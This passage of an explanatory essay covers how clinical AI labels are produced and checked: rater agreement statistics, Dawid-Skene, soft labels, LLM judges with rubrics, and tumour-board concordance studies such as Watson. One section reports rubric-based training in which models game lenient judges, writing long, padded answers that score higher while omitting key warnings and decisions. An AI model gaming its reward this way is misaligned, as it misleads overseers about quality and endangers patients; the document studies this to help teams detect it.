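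*RealICU* (2026), a more recent intensive care study, reports much higher agreement. At least two of five senior physicians labelled each stretch of a patient's stay, and their agreement ranged from 0.826 to 0.985 across four tasks. These tasks differed from those in the Glasgow study, so the results don't contradict each other. The researchers also dropped every stretch on which the physicians disagreed, leaving 930. This makes the labels cleaner, but it means models aren't tested on the patients experts disagree about, who are probably the ones for whom doctors most want advice.

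### Slips and defensible differences

A slip is a mistake that a clinician would correct if someone pointed it out, such as overlooking an allergy. A defensible difference occurs when two competent clinicians read the same facts and stand by different answers. A team should correct slips and record defensible differences, but kappa does not distinguish between them.

In the myeloma study, the senior haematologist settled 143 disputed answers and sorted them by cause:

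| What lay behind the dispute | Answers |
|---|---|
| The two answers meant the same thing | 56 |
| One specialist made an error too small to change a clinical decision | 52 |
| The specialists reached conclusions that would lead to different care | 12 |
| The question or the record was unclear | 10 |
| One specialist abstained | 8 |
| Both were right, but one gave more detail | 5 |

At least 61 of these were not real disagreements, and a better answer form might have prevented them. Only 12 would have affected care. But most of the questions were about what the records contained, and experts have more room to disagree reasonably about which treatment to choose.

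*OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that task. Two oncologists reviewed 50 proposed treatments for invented lung-cancer patients and rated each as supported, partially supported, unsupported or impossible to judge from the information given. They agreed on 34, for a κ of 0.553. The researchers call this agreement "moderate", but it would be "weak" on the scale that Sylolypavan and colleagues use for Cohen's kappa, so these labels are not very informative. The researchers chose 30 of the 50 cases because AI systems disagreed about them, which probably lowered κ.

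In seven of the 16 disagreements, one oncologist wanted to know the patient's general fitness and earlier treatment before judging, while the other accepted the molecular test results alone. In three, they differed over whether approval was enough for crizotinib to count as fully supported or whether it also had to be the best choice. Two more concerned whether a frail patient could have the drug without further review. One oncologist matched the researchers' own labels in all 50 cases, apparently by applying the written definitions strictly, while the other seems to have followed their usual practice. They were partly answering different questions. Stricter instructions would raise κ, but only because the team would have decided in advance which question the oncologists should answer. Ashrafi and colleagues kept both sets of answers instead of forcing a consensus.

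A much larger dataset also suggests that improving the case descriptions matters more than finding the occasional bad rater. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict they were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and removing the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better case descriptions might therefore help, but probably not much, because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

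Other differences come from values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental-health experts to different clinical philosophies, which averaging can't resolve. If one psychiatrist cares most about quick relief and another about avoiding weight gain, they will prefer different drugs even if they expect the same results. The antidepressant team avoids some of this disagreement by asking for the probability of remission under each drug.

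*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 167 eye-image datasets and found that some teams settled the remaining disputes by discussion, some by vote and others by asking a senior clinician. A single grader supplied the labels for 17% of the datasets, and the number of graders was not given for about a third. In *Clinically aligned artificial intelligence for glaucoma diagnosis*, discussion at a consensus meeting reduced disagreement about optic nerve damage from 39% of images to 23%.

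The graders may have learned to see signs they had overlooked, as the retina specialists apparently did in the study by Krause and colleagues, or they may have deferred to whoever spoke most confidently. To guard against deference, the antidepressant team can have each psychiatrist write down her reasons before the meeting and relabel the case alone afterwards. The team should also keep the original labels.

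### Majority votes and shared errors

Voting works well when raters make different mistakes. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time, there are two possible answers, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases. If the three raters err on the same cases, the majority is right in only 80%, the same as a single rater.

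Real panels fall in between. If all the raters get the same 10% of cases wrong and their other errors are independent, a majority vote of three raters is right about 87% of the time. Adding more raters brings accuracy closer to 90%, but never above it.

Agreement statistics can be misleading here, because the panel with the lower κ produces the better labels. If the two answers are equally common, κ is 0.36 for the raters with independent errors and 1 for the raters who err together.

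Shared errors are common because some cases are hard for everyone. *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports that a program missed eight cases of sight-threatening eye disease. A retina specialist who graded the same photographs independently of the reference standard also missed seven of them. If the specialist and the program had been the only two raters, those seven errors would have looked like agreement.

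The voting rule also matters. Suppose five psychiatrists review a patient. Two advise against any drug, and the other three each pick a different one. "No drug" wins with two votes, although most of the panel wanted to prescribe. *Fully automatic HER2 tissue segmentation for interpretable HER2 scoring* guards against this problem when combining five people's labels of breast-cancer tissue. It first uses a vote to decide whether the tissue is invasive cancer, and only then takes the median of the proposed grades. A choice between drugs has no median, but the psychiatrists could vote first on whether to prescribe and then on which drug.

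A team also has to choose how many votes a label needs. *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping* tested a model against labels that required three, four or all five clinicians to see a symptom. Under the strictest rule, a patient could be labelled as not having a symptom that four of the five clinicians saw.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

An ordinary vote gives every rater the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. Their data included anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients' health before surgery. For the psychiatrists, the algorithm would work like this:

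1. Start from the votes. If two of the three psychiatrists choose sertraline for a patient, sertraline gets a provisional probability of 2/3 of being the right answer.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct for the moment. Use them to estimate how often each drug is the right answer, and how often each psychiatrist names each drug when sertraline is right, when escitalopram is right and when mirtazapine is right.
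3. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate the probabilities for each patient. The probability that drug *k* is right is proportional to π(*k*) × θ₁(*k*) × θ₂(*k*) × θ₃(*k*). Here π(*k*) is how often *k* is right overall, and each θ(*k*) is the chance that one psychiatrist would have given the answer she gave if *k* were right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose there are only two candidate drugs and each is the right choice equally often. The algorithm has estimated that one psychiatrist is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. The first chooses sertraline and the other two choose mirtazapine. Sertraline scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072 and mirtazapine scores 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that sertraline is right is therefore 0.072 / 0.090, or 80%, even though the majority chose mirtazapine.

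Without outcomes, the algorithm estimates a rater's accuracy only from how well her answers fit with everyone else's, so it may not identify the best expert. It assumes that the raters' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. If two of three psychiatrists trained in the same department and share a mistaken enthusiasm for mirtazapine, the algorithm will probably rate them as accurate and the third, who is right, as unreliable. It would then give her even less weight than a simple vote would.

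It also needs plenty of labels. With five grades, each rater has 20 separate error rates, so for the 11 Glasgow consultants it would have to estimate 220 error rates, plus four numbers for how common the grades are, from 660 labels. With so few E grades, some of those estimates would be little better than guesses. The original method can even put a rater's chance of making a certain mistake at zero just because that mistake didn't appear in the data.

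*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) offers a version that avoids such absolute conclusions. By default, it starts from a weak assumption that raters are right 60% of the time, which counts as much as about eight earlier ratings. The paper also describes simpler versions, such as one in which all raters have the same error rates.

Pullin and colleagues say that the aim is to estimate each item's true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". Treatments sometimes have no well-defined true class, because two drugs would suit a patient equally well. The algorithm will still estimate one, and will rate the psychiatrist who picks the less popular drug as less accurate.

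### Keeping the spread as a soft label

A team can record how the raters voted on each case instead of keeping only the majority label. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, three raters labelled 1,018 photographs according to whether the patient needed more medication, more water or nothing further before a bowel examination. They were unanimous on 47.2% of the images, and a two-to-one vote settled nearly all the rest. The resulting labels did not show which images the raters had disagreed on.

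A soft label keeps the difference. If two psychiatrists choose sertraline and one chooses mirtazapine, the label is 2/3 sertraline and 1/3 mirtazapine. Training commonly minimises

−Σ *q*(*k*) × log *p*(*k*)

where *q*(*k*) is the label's share for drug *k* and *p*(*k*) is the model's probability. With a single winning label, this error is lowest when the model gives sertraline 100%. With the soft label, it is lowest at 2/3, so the model learns to be unsure where the psychiatrists were divided. A team can score the finished model in the same spirit. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes versions of common accuracy measures that accept probabilities as the reference standard.

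*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) goes further and argues that when the uncertainty is genuine, the spread of experts' labels is the ground truth. That is reasonable for judging whether a remark is polite, one of the paper's examples, but a patient's response to a drug doesn't depend on how many experts prefer it. If two-thirds of psychiatrists prefer sertraline to another drug, the patient's chance of remission could still be 40% on either one. A doctor who sees "sertraline, 67%" could easily take it for the chance of remission, so the display has to make clear that 67% is the share of experts who prefer the drug.

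Soft labels from small panels are also crude. If psychiatrists as a whole were evenly split between two drugs, a panel of three would still be unanimous a quarter of the time. Soft labels preserve accidental errors too, so a wrongly ticked box looks like uncertainty unless someone corrects it first.

The antidepressant team has better labels, because its psychiatrists give probabilities. Suppose they put mirtazapine's advantage over sertraline at 14, 4 and −6 percentage points for one patient, and at 4, 4 and 4 for another. The average is 4 points for both patients, but only the second patient's doctor should be told that the panel agreed. The team should store all the estimates, even if it trains the model on the average. Averages need more care when the label is a dose, because if half the experts would give a large dose and half would give none, the average is a moderate dose that nobody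 recommended.

### Auditing the cases on which everyone agreed

Most teams spend their experts' time on disputed cases. The myeloma study accepted any answer that both specialists gave, without further review. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* did much the same with a program and a human grader, accepting the grade they agreed on for images that had not gone to adjudication. This saves a lot of work but leaves shared errors uncorrected. Two independent raters who are each 80% accurate will agree on 68% of two-answer cases, and about 6% of those agreed labels will be wrong. If the raters always make the same errors, 20% of the agreed labels will be wrong. When one of the raters is the program under test, every error it shares with the other rater is scored as correct.

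The antidepressant team should therefore draw its audit sample at random from all cases. The auditor should not see the existing labels or know which cases caused disputes. She also needs some advantage over the original panel, such as more time, the full medical notes, newer trial results or training in a different place. Otherwise she is likely to repeat its mistakes.

If a reviewer checks 100 unanimous cases and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% would produce a clean sample of that size only about 5% of the time. If she finds six errors among 100 cases drawn from 1,000, the team should expect about 60 in the whole set. Correcting only those six would leave about 54, so the team should look for what the six have in common. If all six patients take a blood thinner, for example, the team can relabel every patient who takes one.

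This kind of audit can catch a missed drug interaction or a badly worded question, but probably not a mistake the whole profession shares, such as the early confidence in flecainide.

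## Labels written or graded by language models

A language model that writes whole treatment plans may need feedback on tens of thousands of plans during training, but three psychiatrists can carefully label only a few hundred patients. A plan also has no single correct wording to compare it with. Teams therefore have clinicians write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and use an AI judge to apply it to every plan.

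For the 46-year-old woman who sleeps badly, the rubric might give five points for asking about past episodes of mania, three for stating a starting dose and two for arranging a review within two weeks. It might also take away five points for recommending a drug that she has reacted badly to. The judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the score is

score = (points earned − points lost) / (all the points that could be earned)

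with anything below zero counted as zero. A plan that asks about mania and states a dose but forgets the review scores 8/10.

The team can use these scores to describe how its model performs, to pick whichever of 50 versions of the model's instructions has the highest average, or to train the model. In training, the model usually writes several plans for the same patient, the judge scores each one, and the training procedure makes plans like those that scored highly more likely. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that a judge used to select or train a model becomes part of the intervention, so its scores shouldn't be the only evidence that the model works.

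### HealthBench

The best-known rubrics of this kind are in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations from OpenAI. Physicians wrote the criteria. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists HealthBench among the tests the company uses to measure progress.

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed physicians' judgements from HealthBench on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. The physicians disagreed most often about whether an answer sought enough context (30.0% of cases) and least often about whether it expressed uncertainty properly (19.2%). They disagreed about emergency referrals in 25.8% of cases.

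In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), three leading models agreed with human graders about as closely as human graders agree with each other. But the choice of judge affects the scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) graded one model with Gemma-4-31B instead of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had used. The model's score was 6.4 points lower on the shared criteria, but Gemma was the more lenient judge on criteria written for individual conversations, so no single correction would make the two sets of scores comparable.

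A harder version, HealthBench Professional, uses clinicians' own conversations with models. About a third of its examples come from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 at launch, and doctors' answers, written with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. In November 2026, *KMed-31B Technical Report* reported scores of 59.08 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.76 for Claude Opus 5, both without extended reasoning. On the hardest 1,000 conversations of the original HealthBench, the same models scored 41.21 and 31.97 respectively.

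The scores in *KMed-31B Technical Report* include a correction for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 lowers the score by 2.94 points, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. *MDIA* (2026) recommends checking this correction against clinicians' ratings. It also criticizes OpenAI, which sells some of the competing models, for publishing only total scores, without confidence intervals or the judge's transcripts.

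The doctors' lower score means their answers met fewer of the criteria. It doesn't show that patients would do better on the model's advice, because the benchmark doesn't measure patient outcomes.

### Omissions and unsafe answers

A judge can check a sentence in a plan against the patient's record, but an omission leaves no sentence to check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They checked the notes against the conversations, then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. A good judge should score the flawed copy below the original. On this test, eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for removed ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

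Rewording the instructions, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not make the judge useful for detecting omissions. Listing the facts in the conversation and then looking for each one in the note helped, because it gave the judge something definite to check. The more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. Physicians may be less prone to this problem. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

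*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in answers to patients' questions about their eyes. A senior ophthalmologist agreed more closely with the AI judge than with a trainee on accuracy (κ = 0.788 versus 0.664), but less closely on completeness (κ = 0.436 versus 0.572). An incomplete answer about treatment could omit a warning that the new drug interacts with one the patient already takes.

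Judges can also pass answers that they should fail. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe how Gershon's group tested a decision-support system for children's medicine. The AI judges agreed with physicians when rating answers on a graded safety scale. But when told to give a simple pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Both results are possible because a judge can put answers in roughly the right order and still set the pass mark far too low. Such a judge could help choose the better of two plans but would fail to block most dangerous ones.

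### A judge that misses every unsafe note

Overall agreement can hide such failures, as Abou Mrad and colleagues show with a constructed example. Clinicians and a judge each label 100 AI-written notes as safe or unsafe, depending on whether the note preserves an instruction about emergency care. The kappas below follow from their counts:

| | Unsafe notes | Unsafe notes caught | Safe notes flagged | Agreement | κ |
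|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes common | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Unsafe notes rare | 5 | 0 | 5 | 90% | −0.05 |
| Judge A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Judge B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 95% | 0.64 |

In each of the top two rows, the judge passes five unsafe notes and flags five safe ones, so it agrees with the clinicians on 90 notes. It catches 90% of the unsafe notes when 50 are unsafe, but none when only five are. Judge A passes every note and Judge B catches every unsafe one, yet they agree with the clinicians equally often.

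Kappa gives some warning here, but a team also needs to know the number of unsafe cases and the share that the judge caught. It needs enough unsafe cases to estimate that share reliably. Judge B's perfect record on five unsafe notes is weak evidence, because a judge that catches only 55% of unsafe notes in the long run would still catch all five about 5% of the time. If unsafe advice is rare, the team should add extra unsafe examples to the test and report the results for those separately.

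### How optimisation amplifies an omission

Suppose the antidepressant team compares two versions of its model's instructions. Version 1 leaves out a needed interaction warning in 5% of plans and version 2 in 30%, but version 2 gives more advice about sleep and exercise. If the rubric has no criterion for interaction warnings, or the judge can't detect when one is missing, version 2 gets the higher score and the team adopts it. Training makes many thousands of such comparisons. Because leaving out the warnings doesn't lower the score, training can remove them while adding material that raises it.

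Mahmoud and colleagues studied this process in a seven-billion-parameter model. They trained it on medical questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three leading models check the results. The weak judge increasingly gave the model credit it did not deserve. All three checkers rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. A common error was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a related fault, in which judges gave high marks for a criterion when the required information was entirely missing.

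With the strong judge, the checkers rejected only 15% to 21% of new credits, but the answers still got worse overall. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

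The rubrics are a likely cause. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. HealthBench has a milder version of the same imbalance, at 76.1% and 22.5%. A clinician can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer could be wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the points. In a simple sum, a reminder to drink fluids can count as much as the correct decision about emergency care, and it is far easier to write. Training a four-billion-parameter model this way raised its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer gets the decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever,"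 the trained model produced nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for that case.

The researchers detected the incentive without any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

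To fix this, they grouped the criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score for getting the decision right from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. But the untrained model did well on those criteria partly by giving cautious answers that left out most of what the case-specific criteria required.

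Both studies trained small models on automatically generated rubrics and used AI judges for the final scoring. Neither measured harm to patients. Rubrics written by clinicians might do less damage. But whoever writes the rubric, training can make a part of care worse without lowering the score if the rubric has no criterion for it or the judge applies that criterion badly.

### Labels from a panel of models

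*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the best evidence for model-assisted labels. The benchmark has 750 cases from real hospital records, with questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Clinicians helped write detailed rules for four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, and medically ambiguous. Three models from different companies then applied the rules separately, and the majority verdict became the label.

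Two clinicians independently reviewed 25 of the cases and agreed on 80% of verdicts (κ = 0.69). The model-assisted label agreed more closely with each of them (κ = 0.87 and 0.81). In a larger sample, where one clinician reviewed each case, the label matched the clinician's verdict in 64 of 70 cases, including all 46 where the three models agreed and 18 of the 24 where they split two to one. A team could therefore save clinicians' time by sending them mainly the split cases, as long as it also audits some unanimous ones.

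But the clinicians judged the evidence in the three models' reports, which they read in random order and without the models' names, and didn't search the patient's record themselves. If all three models had overlooked the same laboratory result, the clinicians would probably have missed it too. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the review was not truly independent, and say they wanted to reserve the clinicians' time for interpreting evidence. With only 25 cases, the gap between the kappas also amounts to roughly two or three verdicts.

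The questions suit this method unusually well because written rules determine most of the answers. For example, the three models can check a rise in creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) against a threshold. No such rule settles whether sertraline or mirtazapine would suit a particular patient better, so the high agreement in these audits may not carry over to treatment choices.

### Rubrics informed by later care

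A rubric might be better if its writer knew what happened to the patient next. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *CLR-voyance*, using a language model to write the rubrics. They split each hospital record at a random point and showed the model both parts. It wrote a question about the patient's care, a reference answer and a rubric. They then trained a smaller model to answer the question from the first part alone, rewarding it for high scores on the rubric.

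The outcome in what Nagar and colleagues call "outcome-grounded" rewards is mostly what the hospital staff did next. The study left out every admission followed by death or readmission within two years, so the rubrics describe the care of patients who did well, and the label is the treatment those patients were given.

That filter doesn't separate good treatment from treatment that patients merely survived. Most of the trial patients who took encainide or flecainide survived. Removing the records of those who died would have removed the evidence against the drugs and made them look like sensible care.

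The trained eight-billion-parameter model scored 84.9% on new cases, against 77.8% for GPT-5. The judge's grades agreed only moderately with those of clinicians (κ = 0.42), and the trained model's answers were almost three times as long as GPT-5's. The blind comparisons by physicians are more informative. Two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-5's in 85.6% of comparisons, but two family doctors did so in only 48.0%. The surgeons valued exhaustive answers, while the family doctors wanted the conclusion first and fewer tests.

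The physicians also noticed that the model sometimes proposed new drugs without mentioning the patient's existing prescriptions. Nagar and colleagues suggest adding a criterion for drug interactions. This shows why clinicians need to read the answers as well as write the rubric, since they can't add a criterion for a problem they haven't noticed.

### Checking the judge and the trained model

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose several checks for teams that use AI judges, but acknowledge that the feasibility and benefits of these checks need testing. The antidepressant team would start by locking the judge, which means fixing its model version, instructions, rubric and scoring rule before the test. Any later change, including an update by the supplier, creates a new judge that needs testing again. In one audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the judge's instruction raised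 the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

Several psychiatrists would then apply the same rubric to the same plans, without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. Their disagreement with each other provides a baseline, because the judge may differ from one psychiatrist no more than her colleagues do. The psychiatrists should work from the original patient records, not a model's summary. They should also review a random sample of the plans the judge passed, because the judge can refer only the problems it detects.

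If the team uses the judge to choose or train a new version of its recommender, it needs a second test on cases that played no part in development. Psychiatrists who did not help to build the judge compare plans from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. Once the team uses the results to revise the recommender, those cases have become part of development, and the next release needs fresh ones.

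These tests don't show what the team lost by using a judge instead of psychiatrists. To find out, the team would have to train two models, one on the judge's labels and one on psychiatrists' labels, with the same starting model, patients, number of labels, training method and computing budget. It would decide beforehand how much worse the judge-trained model could be and still be acceptable.

If about 5% of each model's plans are unsafe and the team will accept a difference of at most two percentage points, a standard calculation gives a sample size of roughly 1,500 plans from each model. Psychiatrists would have to review about 3,000 plans to show that the team can do without their labels. That much work is probably worthwhile only for a system that many patients will depend on.

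Abou Mrad and colleagues found no prospective comparison of this kind among the judge-trained clinical models they reviewed. The closest study, ClinAlign, compared physician-revised rubrics with automatic drafts, but tested the resulting models only on benchmarks. A hospital that buys a finished model can't build a matched model to compare it with, so it has to compare the model with current care and ask the vendor where the training labels came from.

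## Testing agreement with clinicians

A hospital that wants to compare a finished recommender with current care often starts with a concordance study. The model and a group of clinicians each choose a treatment for the same patients, and the concordance is the share of patients for whom they choose the same one. The study needs no follow-up and puts nobody at risk, because no one acts on the model's advice. In cancer care the clinicians are usually a tumour board, a group of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists who meet regularly to agree on a plan for each patient.

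### Running the comparison

The cases should be consecutive patients or a random sample. Leaving out cases the model handles badly raises the score and means it applies to a narrower range of cases. The model gets a written summary of what was known before the decision. Whoever writes the summary shouldn't know what the clinicians decided, because they may give more space to the facts that support that decision.

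The clinicians shouldn't see the model's answer before they choose. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, lists OncoDoc2, a breast-cancer system that agreed with the decisions of a specialists' meeting in 72.9% of cases when the specialists worked without it and 93.4% when they used it. The specialists may have made better decisions with its help, or they may have deferred to it, but either way the 93.4% doesn't measure independent agreement.

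The panel should consist of clinicians who did not label the training data. At least one clinician from outside the panel should answer from the same summaries, to give a baseline for the model's score. The team has to write down what counts as a match before it sees any answers. It also has to calculate the score of a program that recommends the most common treatment for every patient.

### Watson in Bengaluru

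The best-known concordance study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), tested IBM's Watson on 638 breast cancers treated at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, between 2014 and 2016. The researchers counted a match if Watson listed the tumour board's choice as "recommended" or "for consideration".

Watson's 2016 recommendations matched 73% of the board's original decisions. Some of those decisions were two years old by then, so the board reviewed the cases of disagreement again, blinded. Agreement rose to 90% according to results presented in December 2016, or 93% according to the published paper. *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test* (Hagen, 2016) reports that the board changed its decision in 63% of the disagreements. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* interpreted the rise as a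 sign that Watson's advice was up to date with the science.

Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, points out that the board's second look covered only the disagreements, so the score could rise or stay the same but could not fall. About 466 cases had matched the first time. If the board had reviewed those too and changed its mind on 10% of them, Watson could have lost about 47 matches, or 7 percentage points. A second look was reasonable, but it should have covered every case, or at least included a random sample of the matches.

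Coiera therefore trusts only the 73%, and notes that "recommended" treatments alone matched in 46% of cases. The study also excluded four types of breast cancer because Watson had no training on them. Two cancer doctors read the records and entered the details by hand, and nobody measured whether they would have entered the same details for the same patient. Their judgement may account for some of the matches.

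In metastatic disease (cancer that has spread to other organs), Watson agreed with the doctors in 45% of cases. IBM said that Watson wasn't wrong in the other cases, and had often found well-reasoned options that the doctors overrode because of a patient's circumstances. That may be true for some patients, but agreement rates can't test Watson if both agreement and disagreement are counted in its favour.

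### The pooled figure

Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine studies with 2,463 patients and reported an overall concordance of 81.5%. That percentage comes from eight of the studies, where they counted 1,473 matches among 1,807 patients. Their breakdown by cancer stage, however, adds up to 1,522 matches, or 84%. For all 2,463 patients they could count only the "recommended" treatments, which matched in 52.7% of cases.

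Two studies led by Somashekhar supplied 1,000 of the 1,807 patients. The pooled total for breast cancer is too high to be based on the original 73% concordance in Bengaluru, so it must include the gains from the one-sided second review. The average also combines very different results for different cancers. From the counts in the paper, concordance was about 89% for breast cancer and 58% for stomach cancer.

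### Match rules and local practice

Much of the variation in agreement between studies comes from how they define a match. Liu, Wang and He (2026), in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, describe a study that compared ChatGPT's recommendations with a tumour board's for 179 patients with stage II colon cancer. The options were observation, one kind of chemotherapy and a stronger kind. Counting the two kinds of chemotherapy as one raised agreement by 21 points, although the answers had not changed.

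| System and cases | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Watson, Bengaluru, original decisions | 46% ("recommended" only) | 73% ("for consideration" also counts) |
| ChatGPT, stage II colon cancer | 70.4% (three options) | 91.1% (two options) |
| Lung Cancer Assistant, version using guideline rules | 57% (exact match) | 79% (partial matches also count) |
| Lung Cancer Assistant, version using probabilities | 27% (exact match) | 76% (partial matches also count) |

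The last two rows, from the same review as the OncoDoc2 figures, are the most worrying. The two versions of one lung-cancer program look almost equally good under the looser rule, although one matched the recorded treatment exactly about half as often as the other.

A looser rule is fair if the tool is meant to show doctors a shortlist and the list is short. With ten options on the list, the board's choice would often be there by chance. Coiera couldn't tell from the Bengaluru paper how many treatments Watson usually listed "for consideration", and suggests reporting how far down the list the board's choice appeared.

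Local practice affects agreement at least as much. Scientific American reported that an unpublished Danish study found about 33% agreement with Watson, and that the hospital decided not to buy the system. pharmaphorum's *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors* reports 73% agreement for colon cancer and 43% for stomach cancer at one South Korean hospital. IBM attributed the lower figure to differences between Korean treatment guidelines and those of the New York hospital that trained Watson. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, another systematic review, found agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.8% across its 26 Watson studies. Agreement tended to be lower for older patients, for advanced disease and where hospitals had limited access to the recommended drugs.

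A concordance figure therefore depends on both the product and the hospital. The Danish result was a good reason for that hospital to hesitate, since its doctors would have spent a lot of time overruling Watson, but it doesn't show whether the doctors or Watson was right.

### Language models and tumour boards

Recent studies mostly test general-purpose language models. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, gave four of them summaries of 107 consecutive patients with cancers of the pancreas, bile ducts and nearby organs. The summaries came from documents written before the tumour board met. Each model had to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests.

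The board had chosen chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have scored 72.0%. GPT-4o, the best model on its first answer, scored 72.9%, one case more. GPT-5.2 scored 68.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 67.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 48.6%. Newer models have since replaced all four, but a dominant treatment would inflate any model's score in the same way.

The program that always says "chemotherapy" gets a kappa (κ) of 0, while GPT-4o got 0.43 because it correctly identified some of the patients whom the board sent for surgery. Its errors on chemotherapy patients offset most of the resulting gain in raw agreement. All four models did worse on surgery than on chemotherapy, and a wrong answer about surgery could deprive a patient of the chance of a cure.

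Jo and colleagues asked the models about every patient four times, in separate sessions. Two answers from GPT-4o about the same patient agreed only 67.8% of the time, compared with 87.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When they used each model's most frequent answer and left out ties, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 74.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to 66.3%. A hospital could therefore have chosen a different model depending on how many times it asked each question.

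The scoring was also strict in that it classified each plan by its first step. "Chemotherapy, then surgery" therefore did not match "surgery now", even though both plans aim to remove the tumour.

None of this shows how well a person would have done with the same summaries. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* (Tini, Novi and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for 101 patients with tumours of the brain or nervous system. ChatGPT-4 matched the tumour board's decision on whether to give radiotherapy in 76% of cases. A radiation oncologist from outside the board, who read the same summaries and knew neither the board's decisions nor the model's, matched it in 90%. Perfect agreement was therefore not a realistic target, and the model's shortfall is better measured as 14 points below the specialist than as 24 points below a perfect score.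 However, the study tested only one specialist, and others might have matched the board more or less often.

The study also shows that the direction of a model's errors can depend on the reference standard. Tini and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with European guidelines in 61 straightforward cases. It disagreed with the guidelines in 14, each time by leaving out radiotherapy that they recommended. When compared with the board across all 101 cases, it seemed to have the opposite fault. Of its 24 disagreements with the board, 18 were recommendations for radiotherapy that the board did not want, and only six were omissions of radiotherapy that the board had chosen. The board must therefore also have departed from the guidelines in at least eight of the 14 cases where ChatGPT-4 did, perhaps for good reasons, such as a patient's frailty.

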